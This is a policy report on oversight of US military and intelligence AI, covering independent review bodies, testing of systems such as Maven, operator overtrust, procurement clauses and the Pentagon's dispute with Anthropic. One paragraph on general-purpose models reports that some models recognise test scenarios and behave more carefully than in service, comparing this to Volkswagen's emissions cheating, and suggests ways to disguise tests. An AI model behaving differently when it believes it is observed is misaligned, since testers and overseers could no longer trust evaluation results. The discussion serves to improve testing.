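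Leaks are a more serious worry. The main danger is that a reviewer would gather the weaknesses of every system in one place. It would help an enemy to know, for example, that a targeting program fails in snow. Chinese hackers who broke into American telecommunications companies obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was monitoring, as Brookings recounted, and could probably work out which spies the government had identified. A reviewer could reduce this risk by keeping only a basic catalogue and examining test results on the agencies' premises. Clearing a few dozen more people would add little risk in a country where more than a million hold top-secret clearances.

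Finding staff would be difficult. An engineer who understands large AI models can earn far more at a company, and may wait months for a clearance before starting work in government. Patel and Toomey proposed special pay rates, which other agencies already had. In 2024 Homeland Security announced that it would hire 50 AI specialists, twice as many people as the privacy board's entire staff. The outside experts on an advisory committee could help with general methods even without clearances, but many of them would have worked for the companies whose models the reviewer examines. The reviewer would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, which would further shrink the pool of candidates.

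Agencies could also ignore a reviewer that only gives advice. Congress could make ignoring it more awkward by requiring the agency head to answer each recommendation in writing within, say, 60 days, with a copy to the committees that control the agency's budget. An agency that kept using a tool against the reviewer's advice would then have to explain why to people who could cut off its money. That would not protect anyone during the 60 days, and it would fail if the committees did not care. A binding veto would work faster, but it would raise the constitutional problem, and a mistaken veto could leave soldiers without a system they needed.

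### An inspector general or an office under Congress

Congress could create a special inspector general for national security AI. In 2008 it created one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, whose office tracked spending by several departments. Unlike the privacy board, an inspector general can subpoena a company's documents without asking the attorney general, and a single official doesn't need a quorum to act. But the law lets the defense secretary stop some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, and agencies would ask for a similar exception here. The president could also dismiss a special inspector general as easily as he dismissed other inspectors general in January 2025.

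Placing the reviewer in an office under Congress would protect it from dismissal by the president. The head of the Government Accountability Office, for example, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so an office of this kind could not order an agency to switch a system off. That limit matters little if the reviewer's role is only to advise.

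An independent reviewer's main weakness would be its access to information. Intelligence agencies have long resisted audits by the GAO, and legislative committees often face legal limits too. Malik and colleagues compared six legislative bodies, including the US intelligence committees and their British, German and Australian counterparts. They found that the laws giving these bodies access to secret files often exclude particular current operations. They proposed that governments notify such bodies within 72 hours of approving an autonomous cyber weapon, but at most one of the six could lawfully receive that notice. A statute creating a new office would have to explicitly cover systems in current use.

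Lawmakers may also lack the patience for regular inspections. Malik and colleagues cite an older theory that legislators prefer to wait for a scandal or a complaint, because inspections take time and win few votes. Secret AI produces few complaints, since the people it affects rarely know about it. A permanent office with its own staff could do the inspections for lawmakers, provided it did not need a committee chairman's permission to start each one.

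A rebuilt privacy board would have better relations with the agencies and could advise them before they launch a system. But if Congress can fund only one reviewer, an office of its own looks like the better choice for now. Congress can improve an office's access by amending a statute or withholding money, but it may not be able to stop a president from dismissing a board's members.

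## Who should test military and intelligence AI, and how?

An outside reviewer with a few dozen staff would mostly read other people's test results. Its conclusions could be no more reliable than those tests, so it matters who runs them and what they measure. The 2024 Framework required realistic testing, and NSPM-11 has a more general testing requirement, but neither set a pass mark.

### The stages of testing

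When a company builds a program to find armoured vehicles in drone video, its own engineers test it first. They keep some labelled video out of the training data, run the program on that video and count how many vehicles it finds. They can do this every day, which no outsider could. But neighbouring frames from one flight look almost identical, so if some end up in the training data and others in the test, the score will be too high. An independent tester can look for this overlap and ask for the results that the company left out of its sales presentation.

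The agency then runs an acceptance test to decide whether the product does what the contract promised. Engineers who know the test material tend to tune their software to it, even if they aren't trying to cheat, so an independent tester can add video the company has never seen. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether the Pentagon has enough data to check the many systems that companies own. A tester with its own video can at least count a program's errors from the outside, though it may not learn what causes them.

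In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the program in realistic conditions before the military buys it in quantity. These tests also need a realistic opponent. American start-ups sent autonomous drones to Ukraine that turned out to be error-prone, and Russian forces could defeat them with fairly basic jamming. Independence probably matters most at this stage, because a program office under pressure can choose clear weather, its best operators and an enemy who doesn't hide. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), contractors may run some of the earlier developmental tests, but the government conducts the operational ones.

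Testing has to continue after deployment because seasons, cameras and enemy camouflage change. Staff should check samples of the program's output, including video in which it found nothing, to find what it missed. An independent tester would choose the samples and read the logs to see how often operators overruled the program.

The Pentagon divides this work sensibly for major weapons. The armed services run the operational tests, while the operational test office approves the plans and judges the results. Intelligence software often gets weaker oversight. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and builds some of Maven's AI, created its own scheme for accrediting AI models of this kind. One of the first two models it accredited came from its own Maven programme, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*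 (2025). Formal criteria are better than none, but the agency was assessing its own model.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a million travellers include 100 real threats, and a screening tool detects 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other travellers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
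| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The tool classifies 990,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 99 per cent. But a program that never flagged anybody would classify 999,900 people correctly and have an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

Testers therefore need at least two figures. Recall is the share of real threats that the tool catches, here 99 per cent. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here just under 1 per cent. Even good scores on both can mislead if the test was too easy. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024) describes a warship detector that researchers trained on public images. Many targeting teams would consider its combined score for recall and precision quite good, but the researchers concluded that it had limited use for real targeting and that no military was likely to field it.

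Precision also depends on how common the target is. When a vehicle detector scans an armoured column, most of the objects it marks will be armoured vehicles. Over a town full of lorries and tractors, most of its detections could be wrong even if its error rates are the same, so precision measured on a training ground is a poor guide to precision in a city.

For about half of its flags to be correct, the screening tool would need a false-alarm rate of roughly one in 10,000 instead of one in 100. A tester could be about 95 per cent confident that the tool meets that rate if it screened 30,000 harmless travellers without a false alarm. Detection is harder to test, because the tool would have to catch all of about 300 real threats to show with equal confidence that it detects at least 99 per cent, and the million travellers include only 100. The tester would have to invent threats, for example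 by giving officers false travel histories, and the result would depend on how closely those histories resembled those of real threats.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's. Another tool with the same error rates would leave about 98 real threats and 100 false alarms. But if both tools had learned from the same faulty watchlist, they would tend to flag the same innocent people.

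Whether 9,999 false flags are too many depends on what officers do with the people flagged. Questioning each of them for two minutes at passport control may be reasonable if it helps find 99 dangerous people, but detaining each of them for a day is much harder to defend.

### Maven's 60 per cent

The best-known accuracy figures for American military AI are still the ones the ACLU and the Brennan Center cited in 2024: about 60 per cent for Maven, with a much lower figure in snow, and 84 per cent for human analysts. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) attributes these figures to early testing, while the Brennan Center dates Maven's results to 2024.

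The figures come from February 2024 reporting by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who covered the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its use of Maven to identify objects such as tanks. The test report does not seem to be public, so outsiders don't know how many images the testers used, how difficult the images were, or how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

Other early figures are hard to reconcile with these. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate a week into combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. Even after they found some use for it, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both accounts could be true, because software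 that finds 80 per cent of the vehicles in a video can still produce mostly false alarms if it mistakes enough rocks and sheds for vehicles.

Newer accuracy figures are hard to find. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no number. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that performance has "improved dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy rate. Asked in an interview about progress with AI, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that latency had improved by 80 per cent in a year. Latency measures delay, so this figure describes speed rather than accuracy. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, he explained that the task is hard because the object of interest fills, by his estimate, about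 0.02 per cent of a satellite's field of view.

The 60 per cent figure is therefore too old to describe Maven in 2026. The agencies could easily publish a newer one, at least for ordinary vehicles in good weather.

Even the old Maven would have been good enough for some jobs. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software that finds 60 per cent of the tanks in an image is a big improvement if nobody would otherwise look at the image, but nobody should launch a strike based on that software alone. A tester could reasonably approve the first use and refuse the second on the same results.

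### What happened to the operational test office

Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The office reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, as Senator Warren's office (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle's performance, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

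When Hegseth ordered the cut from 126 civilian posts to 30 in May 2025, he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. He expected to save $300 million a year. Only 106 of the posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the office lost fewer people than posts.

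A Senate committee asked the GAO to examine the order's effects. From January to June 2026, GAO auditors compared staffing records and lists of programmes from before and after the order, and interviewed officials in the office and elsewhere in the Pentagon. They did not test any weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, but the group that covers land warfare had shrunk from 19 posts to five.

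The remaining staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, which left the staff without access to test data for about two months. They also had less of the secure space they needed for work on classified programmes. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general in dealings with the armed services, according to Military Times (2026).

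The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. The cuts do not explain all of this drop. Some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. Lawmakers were suspicious of the timing. Senator Warren's office (2025) complained that the Pentagon had sent the senator a list of 251 programmes and the oversight office had removed 94 of them from its website two days later. These totals don't match the GAO's, possibly because the two counts come from different dates.

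The most worrying figure for AI is that in February 2026 the office oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. The Pentagon increasingly uses this fast-track route, which programmes should complete within five years. Staff feared that the armed services could choose it to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law does not explicitly put fast-track programmes under the office, and the GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should. The figure of 15 is for a single point in time, so it doesn't show that coverage fell because of the cuts.

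The auditors established that the office could do less, but they did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result. Much of their evidence about the risk came from the office's own staff, who know the work best but have an interest in a bigger office. But hidden faults can take years to appear, and fewer testers will find fewer of them, so the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. The audit covered weapons in general, and its closest connection to AI is that the reorganisation abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

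By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, calling this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". In mid-August POGO, a watchdog group, found that only the links had been removed and the files were still online, and it published its own copies. Foreign intelligence services could presumably have found the files too, so the main effect was to make the reports harder for everyone else to find.

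### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that soldiers don't have to fight with outdated equipment.

In June 2025 the GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, up from ten years in a similar group in 2019. That is too long to wait for software. During exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. With Maven's help, the 18th Airborne Corps passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a single day.

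Delaying military AI can also lead to civilian deaths. In 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if the military had received AI for its drone cameras sooner. Nobody can check that claim, but a fair test has to count the mistakes people make without AI as well as those they make with it.

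The Pentagon's case is weak in its explanation of delays. Programme managers often blame testing, but the GAO compared testing to a canary in a coal mine because it reveals problems that start with managers' unrealistic plans. Weaker oversight would leave those problems for soldiers to discover.

Faster testing is a better remedy. The GAO recommended bringing testers in when a programme begins, testing in short cycles and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the August 2026 letter from Warren's office, the Pentagon had not acted on any of them. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities, but also to reduce test oversight.

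The argument for speed is strongest for software that soldiers can switch off and engineers can fix within a week. It is much weaker for missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, and for software whose failures go unnoticed.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

A vehicle detector does one job, but a large language model can summarise intercepts, suggest a plan of attack or write code. Such models already contribute to combat. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a June 2026 court filing that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

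No tester can try every question an officer might ask, so the practical approach is to approve a model for particular tasks, such as summarising reports in one language, and treat every other use as untested. The approval is useful only if the software or the commander restricts people to those tasks. Language models also make false statements as fluently as true ones, so their mistakes are harder to spot than those of an image-recognition system that wrongly draws a box around a haystack.

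Updates can also make test results out of date. If an operational test takes six months and the supplier releases a new model every three, the results will be for a version no longer in use. A new version can be better on average but worse at one Arabic dialect. The tester can automatically rerun a fixed set of secret questions after every change and save the slower tests with soldiers for big changes, such as replacing a supplier. Anthropic's Claude provided Maven's language functions until the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove it, and each model that replaces it needs its own tests.

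AI companies have reported that some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Test scenarios often look artificial, with invented countries and unusually tidy documents, and a model that notices these clues may behave more carefully than it would in service. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests, and laboratory checks missed this for years. A language model can also behave differently during tests, even if nobody intended it to. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real cases from an agency's files and by mixing test questions into ordinary work. Both methods require access to classified systems, which is a good reason to have testers with clearances.

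### Operators who trust the machine too much

A test of the software alone leaves out the person who uses it. Kraus quotes an officer's account of approving Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The pace encourages such quick approval. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and warned that people's ability to cross-check them was eroding. Five thousand a day is about one every 17 seconds, although many people share the work.

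The best experiment on American soldiers is fairly encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

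The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. This may reflect their military training, as the researchers suggest. But the cadets had scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who are usually right have less reason to change their minds. The cadets were also students looking at pictures for a small amount of course credit, so the experiment can't show how tired officers behave in a war.

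The researchers also told the cadets either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases after the first description and 4.6 per cent after the second, whereas it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" advisers were no more reliable than the others, and the cadets were relying only on the description. The researchers nonetheless consider the difference a sign of well-judged trust. If soldiers in the field also rely on such descriptions, an unfounded claim that a system has passed its tests could persuade them as much as a true one.

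Better software may not solve the problem, since earlier research found that people miss more of a tool's errors when it is consistently accurate. Too little trust is also dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. An operational test should therefore include some deliberately wrong suggestions and count how often operators accept those and how often they reject correct ones.

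### The evidence a tester would need

The tester should set the pass marks before seeing any results, because a programme office can nearly always find some measure on which its system did well. For the vehicle detector, the evidence might look like this.

| Evidence | Reason to approve | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the use | It names the task, users, terrain and weather | It is so broad that no test could cover it |
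| Error counts | They cover misses and false alarms on unseen video, for each main condition | The programme office offers one overall accuracy figure |
| Comparison with current practice | Analysts do better with the program than without it | The office compared the program only with an older version |
| Deliberate errors | Operators catch most of them in the time they would have in combat | Operators accept nearly everything |
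| Version record | The tested version is the one in service, and major changes trigger new tests | The supplier can change the program without notice |
| Logs | Investigators can reconstruct what the program showed and what the operator did | Nobody keeps them |

Testers can easily forget to compare an AI system with current practice. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out in a study of Air Force AI that users will judge a system against how well they did before they had AI. A detector that misses a third of all vehicles may still help analysts who used to miss half, as long as it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

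Many decisions should be conditional approvals. If the detector works in desert and fails in snow, the tester can approve it for desert and require it to warn users when the ground is white. If it works only when analysts have two minutes for each target, the approval should require that time, and a commander who wants to go faster should have to request another test.

If a war starts before the tests are finished, a commander could give the program to one unit for a few weeks, have a second analyst check every detection before anyone acts on it, and send the logs to the tester, who could use them to begin the operational test the program missed.

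## What can purchasing rules require?

An outside tester can read a program's logs only if the program keeps them and the agency has the right to share them. When a company owns the program, both conditions depend mainly on the contract. Agencies buy much of their AI or build it on models that companies developed. Stanford researchers found that nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 came from industry, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). This reliance on companies explains why the 2024 coalition wanted purchases of national security AI to meet the civilian standards.

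The timing of a requirement matters as much as its wording. Before an agency signs a contract, several suppliers may want the deal and accept conditions to get it. Afterwards, the winner can charge extra for access or refuse it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought software that finds disaster damage in aerial images, but did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so its staff could not share the results with other federal and state agencies. A second FEMA team used an existing contract to meet a deadline, and found that it could not make the supplier test its planning software after the award. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly, and so could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries.

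### Seven useful clauses

The vehicle detector and the border tool from earlier sections show what different clauses would make possible.

| Clause | What the supplier agrees to do | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Describe where the training data came from and what it covers | A reviewer can discover that the detector never saw snow, or that the border tool learned from a faulty watchlist |
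| Test access | Let government testers run the model on their own material, before and after purchase | Testers can count errors on video the company has never seen |
| Audit logs | Build software that records what it showed and what the operator did | Investigators can reconstruct a strike or a border stop |
| Notice of model changes | Tell the agency before replacing or retraining the model | Testers can repeat their tests before the new version enters service |
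| Incident reports | Report serious failures by a deadline, including those that other customers find | The agency can fix or switch off a faulty product before it does harm |
| Portability | Hand over data and technical documents in a form that competitors can use | The agency can leave a supplier whose product fails |
| Limits on use | Sell the product for named tasks only | Nobody can quietly use a summarising tool to choose targets |

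Civilian agencies already have guidance on several of these. M-25-22, OMB's 2025 memo on buying AI, directs them to write terms on testing, privacy, risk management, data ownership and dependence on a single supplier. They should also encourage bidders to offer portable data and models, and run any independent evaluation on data the supplier cannot see. But neither M-25-22 nor M-25-21 covers national security systems, so a targeting programme can use these terms but doesn't have to. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to negotiate enough rights over commercial systems to audit them and monitor their risks.

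A right to information from suppliers is of little use if nobody can judge their answers. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit asked its suppliers to complete worksheets on matters such as how they evaluated a system's performance and prevented people from manipulating the model. A year later the unit found that contractors tended to omit sensitive information, and sometimes basic details about how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

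Incident reports have the same weakness. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and wants independent assessment instead. A supplier may not even know how officers use its model on a classified network, so the agency needs to keep the logs itself. The supplier's reports would be most useful for faults that appear elsewhere, such as when a civilian customer notices that a new version mistranslates a dialect.

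### The fast routes

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs competition and supplies many standard contract clauses. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under these rules can take two years to award, by which time what the agency is buying is no longer innovative. Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to buy software by default through one of two faster routes.

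An "other transaction" is an agreement that is generally exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Congress first allowed these in 1989, as a pilot programme to attract universities and other newcomers to military research. The Pentagon's spending on them grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and Toh and Ayoub report that most of the money has gone to the big traditional contractors. The standard clauses do not automatically apply, so officials have to decide which protections to write in. Companies also have more room to keep the rights to technology that the government paid them to develop.

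The other route is a "commercial solutions opening", which treats everything an agency buys through it as a commercial product. A 1962 law requires contractors that face too little competition to certify their costs on large contracts, but it exempts commercial products. In the 1990s Congress widened the definition of a commercial product to include military technology "of a type" that ordinary customers use. The Pentagon has applied this exemption to licences for the Maven Smart System, apparently because Palantir sells similar analytics to companies for managing supply chains.

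Cost data would help the Pentagon avoid overpaying, but it wouldn't show how often a detector mistakes a tractor for a tank. The loss of standard clauses and data rights matters more to testers, as does the use of consortia, groups of companies that bid together. Consortia receive about half of the Pentagon's other transactions, and public records don't always name every member, so a reviewer may struggle to find out who built a system.

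Officials can ask for all seven clauses under either route. An other transaction can make this easier, because the two sides start with fewer fixed terms. But the government needs someone who knows what to ask for, and officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to technical experts. A short list of compulsory clauses for the fast routes would be a better remedy than returning every purchase to the slow route. Army officials pointed out that five years of development followed by years of maintenance doesn't suit AI.

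### What two studies of the market found

For a March 2026 Brennan Center report on the companies that sell this technology, Toh and Ayoub analysed procurement data and other public records and interviewed experts on AI and defence. They estimated that programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. That figure is very rough because intelligence spending is partly secret and some of the largest examples are contract ceilings, the most that the government may pay. One is a $22 billion deal with Microsoft for AI headsets, which never produced an effective prototype.

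The revenue figures for Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, are firmer. Each company earned about $900 million from the Pentagon in fiscal 2025. In a typical year since 2016, Palantir's defence revenue grew by 54 per cent and Anduril's by 143 per cent. Both are still small beside Lockheed Martin, which earned $76 billion, but they matter more for AI than their size suggests. In 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Some of the start-ups that might compete with Palantir also depend on it for key components, so the Pentagon could still rely on Palantir even if it bought from several companies.

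The two authors worry that the Pentagon is losing the ability to examine what it buys. In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users saw or did in the system, but says it dealt with the problems immediately. The Pentagon has also relied on Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to develop a framework for testing military uses of such models. These cases show that the danger is real, but it is hard to tell how common it is, because public contract databases contain few of the contract terms needed to find out.

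Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO auditors examined 44 contracts and other agreements for 13 AI acquisitions and interviewed the officials responsible. Four of the 13 were Pentagon acquisitions: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, an Army project for AI infrastructure and testing, and a targeting aid for a new infantry vehicle. The auditors chose the cases for variety, so the results cannot be generalized to all federal AI purchases.

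Maven is the most useful of these cases because its staff learned from their early mistakes. Lawyers, buyers and programme officials held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training. They have since written more specific terms on who owns the data, and they are adding performance measures to follow-on contracts. They also gave several suppliers small contracts and tested their products before awarding larger contracts. An agency can refuse a bad deal much more easily before its soldiers depend on the product. The Army refused an offer to license AI for the infantry vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year.

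Other agencies can't easily copy Maven's contracts, because none of the four agencies in the sample systematically recorded what it had learned. The Pentagon planned in 2022 to write a toolkit with standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, but was reportedly still working on it in September 2025. GAO recommended that each agency collect its lessons and put them in a shared repository, and all four agreed. Secrecy should not be much of an obstacle, since a clause that guarantees test access reveals nothing about the target.

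### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

The June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, covers contracts in more detail than most other safeguards. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies can therefore refuse a model update, which a clause requiring only notice would not let them do. A tester could check the new version before the agency approves it, although the memorandum does not explicitly require this.

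By 3 October 2026 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to revise their purchasing processes to quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. This helps oversight too, since an agency that can switch suppliers has more power to demand test access. But NSPM-11 does not require data provenance or audit logs. The White House defined "AI incident response" in the memorandum but never used the term in its public instructions.

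The most contentious provision requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may do so for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for the government's convenience. The rule extends to subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing.

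Those policies require AI to be reliable and forbid unlawful surveillance, so in principle an agency could use the provision against a company that kept selling faulty software. Lawyers at the firm Crowell & Moring, however, read the provision as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

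A later order uses contracts to control what suppliers tell Congress. On 20 November 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House and their agency immediately when Congress requests information about their work or communications with the executive branch. Contractors must withhold communications that officials consider privileged. CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* reports that a company that disobeys could lose its contract and be suspended from future federal work. The order has some basis, since presidents have long claimed a right to keep some internal advice from Congress. But it gives the agency an early warning, and perhaps a veto, when a committee asks a supplier why its targeting software failed. Incident-report clauses should now specify that the reports also go to a reviewer outside the agency.

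### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes of military AI. The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

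Hegseth's January 2026 order to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts ruled out both limits. The disagreement escalated after the military reportedly used Claude in that month's attack on Venezuela. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

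On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The government more often applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

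The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California called the government's measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The judge found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech and barred the administration from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. In early September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk, presumably relying on the second designation, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official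 says*.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld that designation, ruling 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a national security risk. Judge Henderson dissented. The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now, but they treat the government's conduct very differently.

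Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

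### Can a supplier's terms replace public rules?

The government argues that elected officials and the commanders under them, not a company, should decide how to fight within the law. This argument is strong because a supplier that may forbid one lawful use could later forbid strikes on a country where it does business, or withdraw its product during a war because its customers object, and voters could do nothing about it. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarises Hegseth's central point as a right not to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

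The argument justifies buying from another supplier, but it less clearly justifies a label that also stops other contractors from using the product in the department's systems. Whether it does probably depends on how much control the supplier has over the model. A company that can change a model remotely, or train it to refuse certain requests, could disrupt an operation without warning. If the government hosts the model and approves every update, as NSPM-11 envisages, the company's main recourse is a lawsuit, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't disable anything during a battle.

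The ruling may also make suppliers less candid. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. A company that fears the label has a reason not to say when it thinks its model is unfit for a task. The Pentagon needs those warnings, because whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets by itself is partly an engineering judgement, and the model's maker may know best.

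Even so, a supplier's terms are a poor substitute for public rules. They bind only that supplier's customers, and the Pentagon had alternatives. Its May 2026 agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, allow "lawful operational use" of their products, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. A company can also relax its terms at any time, as Anthropic had already done in part. Companies don't necessarily support strict rules either. Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies have portrayed too much regulation as a danger to national security.

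Suppliers also often can't tell whether anyone is obeying their terms. The military used Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the February 2026 strikes on Iran. In June, Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the girls' school, The Next Web reported. If a company cannot find out how the military used its model in a widely reported disaster, it has little chance of detecting the model's use in secret surveillance.

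A contract that permits "any lawful use" rules out only what the law forbids. In both areas where Anthropic set limits, the law permits a good deal that many people would expect it to forbid. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, has bought smartphone location data, and the rules on such purchases leave much to agencies' discretion. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

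The Brennan Center, a member of the 2024 coalition, wants Congress to fill these gaps. Toh and Ayoub propose that lawmakers ban agencies from buying personal data that the Constitution or a statute protects, define how much human judgement autonomous weapons require, and prohibit types that don't meet that standard. Their proposal accepts the government's premise, since members of Congress are elected too. It also avoids relying on a supplier not to change its mind, because a statute would bind every agency and every company.

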